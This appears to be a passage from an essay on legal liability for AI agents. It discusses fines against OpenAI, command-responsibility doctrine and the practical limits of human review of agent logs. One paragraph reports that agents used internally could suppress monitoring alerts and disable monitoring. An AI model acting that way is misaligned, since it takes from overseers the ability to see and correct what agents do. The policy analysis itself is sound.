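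Firms can be fined, but the debate over whether fines deter "entities without bodies to incarcerate", as Mukherjee and Chang put it, is much older than AI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The state may count violations differently, and it also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests its models.

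The doctrine also depends on courts to decide, years later and after hearing witnesses, which measures were necessary and reasonable, but an orchestrator has to decide while its workers are running. If it is too cautious, it will halt sixty agents whenever a log entry looks odd, and the firm may respond by switching the safeguard off.

Humans who review a directing agent's decisions will have a lot to read. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken over five days in July. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 49 hours to read them. The logs also have to be out of the agents' reach. The Associated Press reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's finding that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

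Under the ICTY's notice standard, the firm with the fewest logs would be the safest from liability. "Should have known" is the better standard for firms that deploy agents, because software can easily keep and search records. Lawmakers could also make failing to keep logs a separate offence, so prosecutors would not need to show what the missing logs would have contained.

The same standard could be very harsh on individual employees, however. Suppose the travel firm names one person as the overseer of all 61 agents, and a court treats her as having notice of everything in their logs. She could not have read them all, so she would be liable for little more than holding the post, much as Yamashita's lawyers argued he was. The managers who decided how many agents one person should watch had more power to prevent the harm, and a court should examine their decision first.
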